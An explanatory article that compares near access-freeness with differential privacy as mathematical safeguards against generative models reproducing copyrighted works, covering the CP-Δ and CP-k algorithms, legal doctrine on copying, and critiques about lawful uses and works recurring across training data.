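# Near access-freeness and differential privacy as copyright protection: the comparison in Vyas, Kakade and Barak

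## What the two definitions require

Near access-freeness (NAF) is a mathematical condition on generative models, which are programs trained on large collections of existing work to produce text, images or code. It limits how much any one copyrighted work in the training data can raise the chance of a given output. Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak, computer scientists at Harvard, proposed it in February 2023 in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July. Other researchers had already suggested an older condition, differential privacy (DP), as a safeguard against copying. DP limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation. Vyas, Kakade and Barak argued that privacy and copyright have different requirements, and that those of privacy are stricter.

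A generative model can raise copyright problems at two points. The first is training, which copies protected works and may leave pieces of them in the model's weights. American lawyers treat this largely as a question of fair use, the doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, set that question aside and address the second point, when a user prompts the model and the output closely resembles something in the training data. Generative models don't track where their outputs come from, so a company that ships generated code can't easily check it for copied material. In a blog post of the same title announcing the paper, Barak (2023) showed OpenAI's GPT-3 continuing the first Harry Potter novel from its opening sentence, but noted that the passage probably occurs many times in the training data.

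### The legal test for copying

In the United States a copyright holder who alleges copying must prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) explains that access means a reasonable opportunity to view the original. Posting a work online can create that opportunity. Substantial similarity is vaguer, and the test varies from court to court. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, it depends on whether an ordinary audience would find the works alike in "total concept and feel".

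The plaintiff has to show access because resemblance alone is lawful. The Ninth Circuit held in *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card Co.* (1970) that copying must have caused the similarity. The Supreme Court gave the standard example in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). If two poets who don't know of each other write identical poems, both poems are original and both poets can hold a copyright. Independent invention is not a defense in patent law. Vyas and colleagues turn copyright's causal requirement into a comparison of probabilities between a model that had access to a work and one that did not. They call it an open question how far courts would accept this translation.

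Copyright also covers only the expression in a work, meaning the form its author gave it. The Copyright Act of 1976 excludes ideas, procedures, systems and discoveries, however the author describes them. A cookbook's text and photographs can be protected, but not the method of cooking a dish. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) collects cases that show how much others may use under this rule. Universal could lawfully make a film about a quarrel between a Jewish and an Irish father, the marriage of their children and a reconciliation over the grandchildren, although Anne Nichols had already written a play with that plot. CBS could draw heavily on Jay Robert Nash's books about the gangster John Dillinger because it took facts and hypotheses about how Dillinger was caught. A model that picks up plots, facts and methods from protected books can therefore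 lawfully repeat them in other words.

### Differential privacy

DP is a property of a training algorithm. Let T be an algorithm that takes a dataset D, makes some random choices and returns a model. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in a single record: one contains it and the other does not. (Some definitions swap one record for another instead, which changes the constants but not the idea.) T is differentially private with allowances ε and δ if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set E of possible results,

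Pr[T(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped, so it limits a fall in probability as well as a rise. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. The term δ allows a small additive excess over the limit set by ε. Vyas and colleagues use the strict form, in which δ = 0, for their comparison. The "result" is the whole trained model, so somebody who inspected every weight would still learn very little about whether a given record had been in the data.

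The link between differential privacy and copying predates NAF. In *Synthetic Data Generators*, Bousquet, Livni and Moran (2019) studied programs that take in real examples and produce new ones resembling them. They noticed that a program can do well on the usual measure of success by copying. For example, a program that receives enough jazz tunes and replays them at random matches the statistics of real jazz almost perfectly. The measure therefore leaves open in what sense the output should be new.

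Vyas, Kakade and Barak illustrate differential privacy (DP) with a story about two painters. Lisa has learned to paint by studying the work of her mentor, Mona. She produces a painting L, and Mona says it is just a copy of her painting M. Lisa's easiest defence would be that she never saw M, but she had to study some paintings, and M may have been one of them. Her second defence is that she might well have painted L even if she had never seen M. DP makes this defence precise by requiring that removing M from the training data change the probability of producing L only slightly.

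Elkin-Koren and colleagues restate the argument in terms of copyright. Let E be the event that training yields a model that infringes a work c. If E is very improbable when c is absent from the data, a differentially private algorithm keeps E very improbable when c appears in only one record. The guarantee weakens if c appears in several records.

### Near access-freeness

NAF keeps Lisa's second defence but applies it to the outputs of a finished model. For each copyrighted work C in the training data, whoever applies the definition picks a comparison model, safe_C, that somebody trained without access to C. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model p produces output y when given prompt x. Then p is k_x-near access-free on the prompt x if, for every C,

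Δ( p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x) ) ≤ k_x,

and it is k-near access-free if k_x is at most k for every prompt. Here Δ stands for some measure of how far one probability distribution diverges from another. The stricter of the authors' two main choices is the maximum divergence,

Δ_max(p ‖ q) = max over y of log₂( p(y) / q(y) ),

where y ranges over everything p can produce. It picks out the single output that p favours most strongly relative to the safe model. If k is 0 the two distributions are identical; if k is 1, p can make no output more than twice as likely as the safe model does; at k = 10 the factor is 1,024. The units differ from those of DP, where the factor is e^ε, so an ε of 1 corresponds to about 1.44 bits. NAF also limits only increases in probability, and it covers one output at a time, which brings it closer to private prediction, a weaker form of DP, than to DP itself.

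Near access-freeness depends on the choice of safe model. The most literal choice is leave-one-out, which deletes every record that contains C and runs the same training algorithm on the rest. This requires a separate training run for every copyrighted work, which is impractical for a large model. Vyas, Kakade and Barak propose sharding as a practical substitute. They split the data into two disjoint halves, train a model q₁ on the first and q₂ on the second, and let safe_C be whichever model did not have C in its half. Two training runs are then enough for all the works, provided that no work occurs in both halves. A model trained only on material older than C would also qualify. They leave open the choice of safe model and the acceptable value of k, which they expect to differ between, say, a poem and an image.

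What the definition buys is a bound on the chance of copying, and the derivation is short. If p is k_x-near access-free on x under the maximum divergence, then for every single output y

p(y|x) ≤ 2^(k_x) · safe_C(y|x).

Now take any set of outputs and add up both sides over its members. The inequality survives the addition. Let the set be V_C, all the outputs substantially similar to C, and the result is

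p(V_C|x) ≤ 2^(k_x) · safe_C(V_C|x).

The model's chance of producing an output in V_C, the set of outputs too close to C, is at most 2^(k_x) times the chance that a model without access to C would do so. The bound holds for every set of outputs, including whichever set a court would find substantially similar to C, so it doesn't require a precise definition of substantial similarity.

The other choice for Δ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the logarithm of the same ratio over the outputs of p instead of taking its maximum. This average can be low even if a few outputs have very high ratios, so the corresponding bound needs the extra assumption that this logarithm is seldom far from its average. The bound also includes a small additive term for the exceptions, much like the δ in DP.

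This guarantee is useful only if safe_C(V_C|x) is tiny. Vyas and colleagues expect it to shrink exponentially with the length of the work. In one experiment, they trained a model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, after adding many copies of two images that stood in for copyrighted works. They then filtered its outputs against two sharded safe models. The filtered model had a k of about 501 bits, which allows it to be up to 2^501 times as likely as a safe model to produce a given picture. But they estimate that a safe model would produce a given picture with a probability of around 2^(−7680), so the filtered model's probability is still below 2^(−7000). That estimate covers only exact reproduction. The set of substantially similar pictures is far larger, and they give no figure for it.

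Sometimes the safe model is likely to output C, as when the prompt contains C and an instruction to print it. Any competent model will comply, including one that had no access to C in training. The NAF condition can still hold, but the bound is uninformative because its right-hand side is close to 1 or above it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak accept this outcome and compare it to pasting a protected text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software. That seems right for so crude a case, and Cohen also attributes the copying to the user. The guarantee is therefore relative, since NAF limits only how much access to C adds to the chance of copying, and the prompt alone can make that chance high.

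### Building a near access-free model

A definition this strict might have been impossible to satisfy without ruining the model. The authors' first algorithm, CP-Δ (for "copy protection"), shows otherwise, at least when the two sharded models agree to some extent. It removes duplicates, splits the data and trains q₁ and q₂ as above. It then combines them, under the maximum divergence, by the rule

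p(y|x) = min{ q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x) } / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the minimum over all outputs, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The combined model gives an output substantial weight only if both models do, at least before the division by Z(x). An output that q₁ memorised from its half of the data should be very improbable under q₂, and the minimum takes the lower figure. Barak pictures the memorised works as spikes in the two distributions, in different places because the halves are disjoint, which the minimum flattens.

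How large is k? The minimum never exceeds either q₁ or q₂, so p(y|x) is at most q₁(y|x)/Z(x) and at most q₂(y|x)/Z(x). One of those two is the safe model for any given work, and k_x is therefore at most log₂(1/Z(x)). It remains to find Z(x), and for that the authors use the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of |q₁(y|x) − q₂(y|x)| over all outputs. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any one event, and it runs from 0 for identical models to 1 for models with no output in common. For every y, the difference |q₁ − q₂| equals q₁ + q₂ minus twice the minimum. Summing over y gives 2·TV = 2 − 2Z, so Z = 1 − TV and

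k_x ≤ −log₂(1 − TV).

A worked example in the paper shows the construction at its best. The data contain two copyrighted works, C₁ in one half and C₂ in the other, and each model has memorised the work in its half. The first model, q₁, outputs C₁ half the time and otherwise draws from a distribution q that both models have learned. The second, q₂, does the same with C₂. The example assumes that q never yields either work. The probability of C₁ is 1/2 under q₁ and 0 under q₂, so the minimum is 0, and likewise for C₂. For any other output y, both models give q(y)/2, so the minimum is also q(y)/2. These minimums add up to 1/2, and dividing each by 1/2 gives q(y). The combined model is therefore q, which never outputs C₁ or C₂.

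The combined model's k is still 1 bit, entirely because each innocent output is now twice as likely as under q₁ or q₂. The maximum-divergence bound is exact here. The models q₁ and q₂ differ by 1/2 at C₁ and by 1/2 at C₂, so their TV is 1/2, and the bound is −log₂(1 − TV) = −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit.

The KL version of CP-Δ replaces the minimum with the square root of q₁·q₂. In this example it gives the same combined model, whose true KL divergence from either safe model is also 1 bit. Its general bound is −2·log₂(1 − H²), where H² is the squared Hellinger distance, or 1 minus the sum of those square roots. Here H² = 1/2, so the bound is 2 bits, twice the true value. The bound is loose because the proof adds the divergences from both safe models, when only the larger one counts.

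The bound on copying depends on how much the two models being combined overlap in their outputs, as measured by total variation distance (TV). With a TV of 0.01, the combined model stays within 0.01 of both of them and copies at most about 1.01 times as often as the safe model. With a TV of 0.99, the factor is 100, or 6.6 bits, which is still harmless if the safe model's chance of copying is exponentially small. As TV approaches 1, the factor grows without limit, and if the two models have no output in common, no model can satisfy the condition for a finite k.

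Vyas and colleagues measured the overlap on language models trained on separate parts of C4, a large collection of web text, applying CP-Δ to one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The bound on k_x averaged 7 per cent of the entropy of the next token (a measure of how unpredictable that token is) for models with 350 million parameters, and 13 per cent for models with 125 million. The combined models also predicted text slightly better than either of the original models alone. If those averages held throughout a passage, the chance of reproducing it would fall exponentially with its length, though the researchers call this reading crude and say its assumptions will not strictly hold. They took the averages over random stretches of the training text. The two models should differ most when a prompt opens a passage that only one of them has memorised, and k_x can then be far above its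 average.

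## What near access-freeness relaxes, and the replies

NAF and DP both limit a ratio of probabilities, but Vyas and colleagues argue that NAF, as a definition made for copyright, can drop several of the requirements that make DP hard to meet. They therefore reject the reading of NAF as DP with k in place of ε.

### Privacy and copyright as goals

Privacy concerns a person, so a model that reveals somebody's medical diagnosis violates that person's privacy whatever words it uses. The form of the output matters for copyright, which protects only the expression in a particular work. C therefore stands for one picture in the definition of NAF, not for everything a painter has made. A model may learn a painter's style from many pictures without any output depending on any single one. Vyas and colleagues do not count that as infringement, because nobody can copyright a style.

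Privacy and copyright also tolerate very different amounts of leakage. A diagnosis may be a single yes or no. Suppose a model trained without a patient's record would answer "yes" half the time. With k = 1, a model trained on the record may double that probability and answer "yes" every time, so one bit is enough to expose the patient. One bit of a novel, however, is useless to someone trying to copy it. The US Copyright Office regards names, titles, slogans and other short phrases as uncopyrightable because they contain too little authorship, and Vyas, Kakade and Barak infer that a few leaked bits are unlikely to infringe. A copyright guarantee can therefore work with a k far too large for privacy. But this is only a difference in how much leakage one allows, and anyone could run DP with a large ε.

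Privacy also requires that the output not reveal whether a person's data were in the dataset. Copyright law allows a model's output to make it obvious that the model learned from a certain book, provided that the output doesn't reproduce the book's protected expression.

### Outputs only, and an upper limit only

DP covers the weights, so a model whose weights encoded the entire training set would violate it completely. The same model could still satisfy NAF if it never produced anything close to a protected work. Whether the weights could themselves infringe is a separate legal question. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, also favour assessing copyright risk by a model's outputs, and object to treating evidence that a model has memorised a text as proof of copying.

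Like NAF, private prediction, which Cynthia Dwork and Vitaly Feldman introduced in 2018, protects only outputs. But it limits changes in both directions, so a record may neither raise nor lower the probability of an output by more than a factor of e^ε. NAF keeps only the upper limit, since a copyright holder wouldn't complain that a model reproduces the work too rarely.

An example in the appendix to Vyas and colleagues' paper shows how much this matters. One learning algorithm runs on two datasets that are the same except that one contains the picture y₁ and the other the picture y₂. Each resulting model produces the picture it was trained on with probability μ and the other picture with probability μ². Both models give every other output the same probability. If μ is 0.01, then μ² is 0.0001, so training on a picture makes the model 100 times as likely to reproduce it.

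CP-Δ, the algorithm that combines two models by taking the lower probability for each output, starts from 0.0001 for both pictures. The total variation distance between q₁ and q₂ is 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099. Dividing by 1 − 0.0099 brings each picture to about 0.000101. That is 1.01 times its probability under the model that never saw it, so k is about 0.014 bits. (The paper prints the combined probability as roughly μ(1+μ), but its own argument gives μ²(1+μ).)

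A two-sided rule would also forbid the combined model p from making y₁ much less likely than q₁ does. Then p(y₁) would have to be close to both 0.0001 and 0.01. The product of the factors p(y₁)/0.0001 and 0.01/p(y₁) is always 100, so at least one of them must be 10 or more. The best compromise is p(y₁) = 0.001, which still makes copying ten times as likely as without access. In general the factor cannot fall below 1/√μ, so the two-sided rule does worse as μ shrinks, while CP-Δ does better.

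### A chosen safe model and no added noise

DP compares the same algorithm's outputs on neighbouring datasets, whereas the safe model in NAF can come from a different algorithm. The safe model could, for example, be trained on a small collection that somebody has checked for unlicensed material.

NAF also needs no added noise, whereas private training methods usually inject randomness to hide the effect of each record. CP-Δ uses ordinary training as a black box and needs only the two trained models and their output probabilities.

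A second algorithm, CP-k, can start from an ordinary model p trained on all the data. It draws an output y from p, computes log₂(p(y|x)/q(y|x)) for each of the two sharded models q, and accepts y if neither value exceeds a chosen threshold. Otherwise it draws again. If it accepts a fraction ν of the draws, each accepted output becomes 1/ν times as likely, so the resulting k is at most the threshold plus log₂(1/ν). In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the threshold was 500 bits and the algorithm accepted 96.5 per cent of the draws, which adds 0.05 bits to the bound. None of the 2,000 images that Vyas and colleagues sampled from the filtered model copied either of the two planted pictures. A lower threshold gives more protection but rejects more outputs. If CP-k accepts only half the draws, this adds just one bit to the bound, but the filtered model may behave quite differently from the original.

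### From private prediction to near access-freeness

For all these differences, private prediction implies NAF under the right choice of safe model. Let T be a mechanism that takes a dataset and a prompt and returns an output, and suppose that it satisfies private prediction with allowance ε. Define p(y|x) as the probability that T returns y when it has the full dataset D. For the safe model, take the leave-one-out choice and run T itself on D without C. If C occurs in only one record, the two datasets are neighbours, so

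p(y|x) = Pr[T(D)(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D₋C)(x) = y] = e^ε · safe_C(y|x),

where D₋C is the dataset without C. This is the NAF condition with k = ε·log₂e, or about 1.44ε bits. DP for the whole trained model implies private prediction, because sampling an output from a private model reveals nothing more about the data than the model does. A developer who can afford DP therefore gets a form of NAF as well.

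The converse fails. One counterexample is a generator built without the dataset, plus a filter that blocks every work in the dataset. Suppose that C is the only work in the dataset and that the unfiltered generator would output C with probability 0.001. With C in the data, the filter cuts that probability to zero and makes every other output 1/0.999 times as likely. Compared with the same mechanism run without C, the system has a k of about 0.0014 bits. But it violates private prediction for every ε, because no finite multiple of zero reaches 0.001. Anyone who received C from the system would know that C was not in the dataset. This leaks information about the dataset but does not harm the owner of C.

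The implication from privacy to NAF depends on building the safe model from the same mechanism. Elkin-Koren and colleagues describe a learner that ignores its training data and always produces an original work z. It is private with ε = 0 and infringes nothing. But if the chosen safe models never produce z, the ratio of probabilities is infinite and the learner fails NAF for every k. Leave-one-out safe models avoid this problem, because the same learner run without C also produces z, which makes k equal to 0. A system can therefore satisfy DP but fail NAF when the safe model is badly matched, so NAF is not simply a weaker form of DP.

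Private prediction accounts for the randomness of both training and sampling, so the p in the derivation is an average over many possible training runs. The model from a single run may be far from that average, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that this model satisfies NAF.

### A private counterpart to CP-Δ

Elkin-Koren and colleagues accept that NAF relaxes DP in several respects, and they think its one-sidedness suits copyright. They doubt that the other relaxations gain as much as they seem to. Their Proposition 1 proves a result for DP close to what CP-Δ achieves for NAF. Let A be an ordinary learning algorithm that trains on m examples, and let α be the average total variation distance between two models that A trains on independent samples. Then some algorithm B satisfies the looser form of DP, with allowances ε and δ, and its outputs on average follow nearly the same distribution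 as A's. The gap is at most 2α/(1+α), which is about 0.02 when α = 0.01, plus a term proportional to a number η that the designer chooses. The corresponding gap for CP-Δ is at most the distance between its own two models, so the losses in quality are comparable.

B needs far more data than CP-Δ. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to (m/(ηε))·log(1/δ), apart from smaller logarithmic factors. With η = 0.1, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, this expression is about 138 times m, whereas CP-Δ needs 2m. A model that already trains on much of the public web can't get that much more data. The proposition also compares A's output with the average over B's internal randomness, so any single model that B returns might produce a much narrower range of outputs than A. The proposition does show that a generic conversion of this kind is not unique to NAF, but the conversion in Vyas, Kakade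 and Barak still has a large practical advantage.

### Suppressing what the law allows

The main objection of Elkin-Koren and colleagues is legal. They treat both NAF and DP as forms of algorithmic stability, meaning that no single training example may have much influence on the result. Copyright law often allows and even encourages a work to have a great deal of influence, so a condition that limits all influence will suppress lawful outputs along with infringing ones.

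The easiest case is a work whose copyright has expired, such as a nineteenth-century novel. Ordinary DP protects it like every other record, while NAF applies only to copyrighted works. Elkin-Koren and colleagues concede that DP could also exclude such works if it distinguished protected records from public ones.

Unprotected elements inside a protected work are a harder case. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court let Baker publish a book that drew heavily on the charts and examples in Selden's, because the book-keeping system they illustrated was free to use. In *Lotus v. Borland*, a federal appeals court let Borland copy the menu commands of the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 because it considered them an unprotected method of operation. Two photographs of the same person will look alike partly because of the person's face, which belongs to neither photographer, though the lighting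 and composition may be protected. Haviv and colleagues explain that courts handle such mixtures by filtration, first removing the unprotected elements and then comparing what is left. After filtration, a news report may have only "thin" protection, against near-verbatim copying, while a novel's protection is "thick" and can extend to its characters and narrative structure.

NAF compares probabilities without any such filtering. Barak calls the definition stringent because it limits the number of bits that can leak from C into the output under any transformation. His example is Andy Warhol's series of portraits of the musician Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Some of the portraits differ from the photograph in many pixels, but the changes can be described in a few bits. A measure that ignores surface form can detect this kind of disguised copying, but it will also detect an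 idea that a model has put into entirely new words.

NAF's bound on copying holds for every set of outputs, so it also limits those that repeat an unprotected idea from C. For example, CBS was free to use Jay Robert Nash's theories about the gangster Dillinger. If a model without access to Nash's books would offer one of these theories once in a million answers, a near access-free model with k = 10 can offer it at most about once in a thousand, however useful the theory might be to the person asking.

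The objection has less force for ideas that many works share, because the safe model will have learned them from other sources and will express them freely. The definition also restricts short ideas less than long ones. If the safe model would state a fact once in a thousand answers, a model that meets the definition with k = 10 can state it every time. The definition mainly suppresses material that is both rare and detailed, which includes most protected expression but also a good deal of original research. Vyas and colleagues write that copyright explicitly allows a model to use the ideas in its training data, which is true, but their definition only approximates the law on this point.

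Some copying of expression is also lawful. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court held that 2 Live Crew's rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use, although it took recognisable parts of the words and music. Copying a trivial amount is also generally lawful, unless the fragment is the heart of the work. Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the example of the line "E.T. Phone Home". Vyas and colleagues leave out fair use, which they say makes their definition more conservative. They admit that the maximum divergence might rule out models that are arguably safe. For long texts, they suggest looser measures, under which ten pages of output might contain 100 words from a protected work if the words are spread out.

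### Whether other safe models would help

Since NAF leaves the choice of safe model open, one might choose a safe model that allows for lawful influence. For a song, this could be a model that was trained on the song but learned only what it may lawfully take, including how to parody the song. Elkin-Koren and colleagues call this perhaps the more exciting use of NAF, but their Proposition 2 shows that no single model can stay near two safe models that are far apart. If the total variation distance between safe models q₁ and q₂ is at least α, every model p gives some output a probability at least 1/(2(1−α)) times the smaller of the probabilities that q₁ and q₂ give it.

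A short calculation gives a slightly stronger result. If p satisfies NAF against both safe models, then p(y) ≤ 2^k · min{q₁(y), q₂(y)} for every output y. Adding up both sides over all outputs gives 1 ≤ 2^k · (1 − TV), or

k ≥ −log₂(1 − TV).

CP-Δ achieves this value, so no other way of combining the two models can do better under the maximum divergence. The printed proposition has an extra factor of 2, which makes it one bit weaker. By itself the limit is mild, since k has to reach 20 bits only when the total variation distance is within about a millionth of 1.

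The main problem is that near access-freeness can suppress particular lawful outputs. Let safe_C be a model that has learned the song C and produces a certain lawful parody z with probability 0.01. Let C′ be an unrelated novel whose safe model had no exposure to the song and produces z with probability 10⁻¹². A near access-free model must satisfy the condition for both works. At k = 10, it can therefore produce z with probability at most about 10⁻⁹, ten million times less than under safe_C. The novel's safe model imposes this limit even though the parody takes nothing from the novel.

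To avoid this, every safe model would need to have learned from the song in the same lawful way. Someone would then have to train models that take ideas and parodies from protected works but never their protected expression, and anyone who could do that would have little need for NAF. Elkin-Koren and colleagues suggest relaxing the condition so that a safe model blocks an output only where someone can establish a link between it and the protected work. They also note that a developer could treat a breach of the NAF inequality as a flag for further examination rather than an automatic veto. More broadly, they would use such algorithms to measure how original the elements of a work are, and leave courts to decide infringement.

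### Cohen's answer

Cohen agrees with nearly all of this criticism but thinks it addresses a claim that Vyas and colleagues did not make. In an appendix to the 2026 version of the paper, Cohen calls the claim that copyright can be reduced to privacy a "straw man", since it would be foolish to let a mathematical formula govern all of copyright law for generative models. Their paper supports this defence. Vyas and colleagues state that their work cannot guarantee the absence of infringement in all settings, and they cite Elkin-Koren and colleagues on the differences between copyright and privacy.

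Cohen's more substantial point is that a developer needs a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement, and such a condition can be useful even if it is too strict. It will exclude some lawful outputs, which later work can try to recover. A model's failure to meet the condition does not show that it infringes. The proposition that an original model can fail NAF is therefore inconvenient for NAF but does not refute it.

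Cohen's defence answers Elkin-Koren and colleagues' warning against adopting stability as a standard for establishing infringement. A court that treated every breach of NAF as copying would find original work infringing. The defence is weaker against their warning about filters. If most companies filtered their models in this way, the public would lose access to lawful parodies, facts and ideas even though no court had ruled against them. The size of that loss depends on how often useful material comes from one protected source, which they do not estimate. The defence also addresses only the objection that NAF is too strict. Elkin-Koren and colleagues also argue that it is too lenient when protected expression recurs across the training data, and if they are right, satisfying NAF is not sufficient to rule out infringement.

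## Works that recur across training examples

DP limits the influence of a single record, but a copyrighted work can be spread over many records. A song's lyrics may be on hundreds of websites. A novel may enter the training data as a scanned book, a translation, a film script and quotations in reviews. If every web page counts as a record, removing one page with the lyrics leaves all the others, and a model trained on the rest can still memorize the song. The DP inequality can still hold, because it compares two models that were both trained on the lyrics.

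### Who raised the objection

Vyas, Kakade and Barak do not use this point against DP in the July 2023 version of their paper. They mention recurrence there only as a condition on their own safe models. They write that it is probably important to remove duplicates, so that the same protected material does not appear in too many training samples, and their main theorem assumes that each work appears in at most one sample. In his blog post, Barak calls privacy and copyright protection distinct and refers readers to the paper for the comparison. Cohen even counts all three among the researchers who suggested that DP should prevent copying once the data contain no duplicates.

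*Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a month after the first version of Vyas, Kakade and Barak's paper, names three obstacles to using DP against infringement. Private training takes more computation, nobody has worked out which ε would suit copyright, and it is hard to define the single example that a model should not memorise. The paper illustrates the third obstacle with a developer who scrapes lyrics from music websites to build a songwriting aid. The same song turns up several times, and each copy counts as a separate record. The developer trains with DP but does not remove the duplicates, the model reproduces whole chunks of the song, and the lyricist sues a songwriter who used the tool. DP hides what is peculiar to one record, so it need not hide a passage that many records share.

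Removing duplicates would have solved that case, but it does little for another of their examples, in which different pictures all carry the same trademark in the same position. Getty Images complained of a similar problem when it sued Stability AI, whose image generator had reproduced the Getty watermark. A basketball player's distinctive tattoo raises the same difficulty if the data contain thousands of different photographs of the player.

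Henderson and colleagues also apply the point to NAF, whose algorithms need each work to appear in one training example, or at most a small fixed number. They doubt that software that compares only surface text or pixels can ensure this. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, criticises both definitions on similar grounds and adds that it is hard to find out how many documents contain a given piece of information.

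### How recurrence defeats sharding

NAF fits copyright better than DP does in one respect, which is that its condition applies to each work C rather than to each record. A model that often copied a recurring work would therefore fail the definition, provided that the safe model was in fact safe. Sharding can undermine that safety, because CP-Δ, the algorithm that combines models trained on two halves of the data, relies on one half lacking C, and a recurring work can appear in both.

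Suppose instead that both halves contain C, and that the models q₁ and q₂ each output C half the time and otherwise draw from the same distribution q. The two models are identical, so their total variation distance is 0, and the combined model, which takes their minimum, is the same as either one. It also outputs C half the time, but its computed k is −log₂(1 − 0) = 0, the best possible score. This k is correct relative to q₁ and q₂, but neither is a safe model, because both were trained on C. If a model without access to C would produce it with probability 2^(−1000), the combined model's true k is at least 999 bits.

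This can also happen when the copies are unevenly spread. Suppose q₁ outputs C half the time, as before, and q₂, whose half of the data contains fewer copies, outputs it one time in ten. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.1 for C and q(y)/2 for every other output y. These add up to 0.6, so the combined model outputs C with probability 0.1/0.6, or one time in six. It copies C more often than q₂ does, while the bound on k is 0.74 bits.

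Repeated works affect what the experiments on NAF can show. In the CIFAR-10 test, about 2 per cent of some 50,000 training images, or roughly a thousand, were copies of two planted pictures. Vyas and colleagues left the duplicates in but put the copies of one picture in one half of the data and the copies of the other picture in the other half, which they could do because they had planted the copies themselves. In the language-model test, they measured how closely two models trained on separate parts of C4 agreed. A passage that both models have memorised makes them agree more, which lowers the computed k, so a low average k cannot show that the two parts have no works in common.

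### Works in m records

If no work occurs in more than m records, Vyas and colleagues split the data into m + 1 shards instead of two. The records containing a given work can fall into at most m shards, so at least one shard lacks the work, and the model trained on that shard is safe for it. CP-Δ then takes the minimum over all m + 1 models, and its bound of log₂(1/Z(x)) on k still holds.

With m = 9, there are ten models, each trained on a tenth of the data. Suppose that nine of them output C half the time and otherwise draw from q, while the tenth always draws from q, which never yields C. The minimum probability across the ten models is 0 for C and q(y)/2 for every other output y. Z is therefore 1/2, k is 1 bit, and the combined model is q, so one model that has not memorised C is enough to suppress it even though the other nine have.

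However, all ten models have to score every possible output, each learns from much less data, and every added model can only reduce the overlap Z and so raise the bound on k. CP-k, which screens the outputs of an ordinary model, avoids some of these drawbacks because the ordinary model can still train on everything and only the ten safe models need small shards. Each draw then takes up to eleven probability calculations. A developer who knows where the copies are may need fewer shards if copies of the same work are kept together. Removing duplicates doesn't always bring m down to 1, since a record may contain more than one work. For example, an anthology and a critical essay can both print the same poem without being duplicates of each other.

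DP needs no new algorithm for recurring works, but its guarantee weakens. Take the strict form, with δ = 0, and remove the m records that contain C one at a time. Each removal changes the probability of an event E by a factor of at most e^ε, so after m removals

Pr[T(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^(mε) · Pr[T(D₋C) ∈ E].

This weaker guarantee for a group of records is called group privacy. With m = 9 and ε = 1, the factor is e⁹, or about 8,100. In the looser form of DP, the additive term also grows, to about 4,700 times δ. To keep the factor for nine records at e, the developer would have to train with ε = 1/9, which generally means adding more noise.

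A factor of 8,100 would be useless for privacy, but it is only 13 bits, which is tolerable for a long text. If a model without access would reproduce a certain lyric with probability 2^(−1000), nine copies in the data raise the limit for the trained model to about 2^(−987). At roughly 690 copies the limit reaches 1, which guarantees nothing, and a hit song could well be on that many web pages.

DP therefore handles recurring works better than sharding does. Its guarantee weakens gradually and separately for each work. A developer can train the model without knowing how often any work occurs, but needs that number to determine how strong the guarantee is for a given work. Sharding requires the developer to set a limit on m in advance, based on the most widely copied work. If a work turns out to be in every shard, sharding gives it no protection.

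### Copying from another source

The legal version of the objection is broader, because protected expression can reach a model through works that nobody would call copies. Elkin-Koren and colleagues call both definitions under-inclusive for this reason, and use Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince as an example. In their account, Lynn Goldsmith authorised Warhol to use her photograph as a reference for a single illustration, and Warhol made sixteen works from it. If the training data contain Warhol's portraits but not the photograph, an output that draws heavily on Goldsmith's expression may still infringe her copyright, even if the portraits were fair use. Deleting the photograph would not help, because it is not in the dataset. Sharding would not help much either, since a random split into two halves would put all sixteen portraits in the same half only about once in 33,000 attempts.

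Courts already accept this indirect form of access. Elkin-Koren and colleagues explain that plaintiffs in music cases usually show access to a composition by showing access to a recording of it, without having to prove that the defendant saw the sheet music or could read it. Short extracts can also add up. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the plaintiffs argued that users could piece together whole books from the snippets in Google's search results. The court rejected the argument, but only because Google had limited the number of snippets and blocked certain pages. A training set full of book reviews may similarly hold a good part of a novel, with a different passage in each record.

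Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023) go further in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* and argue that NAF misreads the law. They write that it is no defence to say you would have copied the work from somewhere else if you had not copied it from the plaintiff. Cohen quotes this passage and calls it the sharpest criticism of NAF. It undermines the painter Lisa's second defence, that she might well have painted L even if she had never seen Mona's painting M. If that is true because Lisa also owned a postcard of M, she still copied M.

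Cohen agrees that the defence would fail in court. If a model's output is substantially similar to a work in its training data, the defendant had access to that work through the model. NAF can still make such outputs improbable, whether or not a judge would accept the comparison with a safe model as a defence. But it matters a great deal that the safe model has had no access to the work by any route, including postcards.

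### Golden datasets and the clean room

Cohen accepted that copies, derivatives and snippets would undermine any guarantee based on NAF or DP if nobody accounted for them, and responded by defining a "golden" dataset. A dataset is golden if, for every work still in copyright, at most one item in the dataset derives from it. "Derives" has the sense that matters for copyright here, and each work counts as deriving from itself. A golden dataset can contain the cover of the Beatles' album *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. It can contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright.

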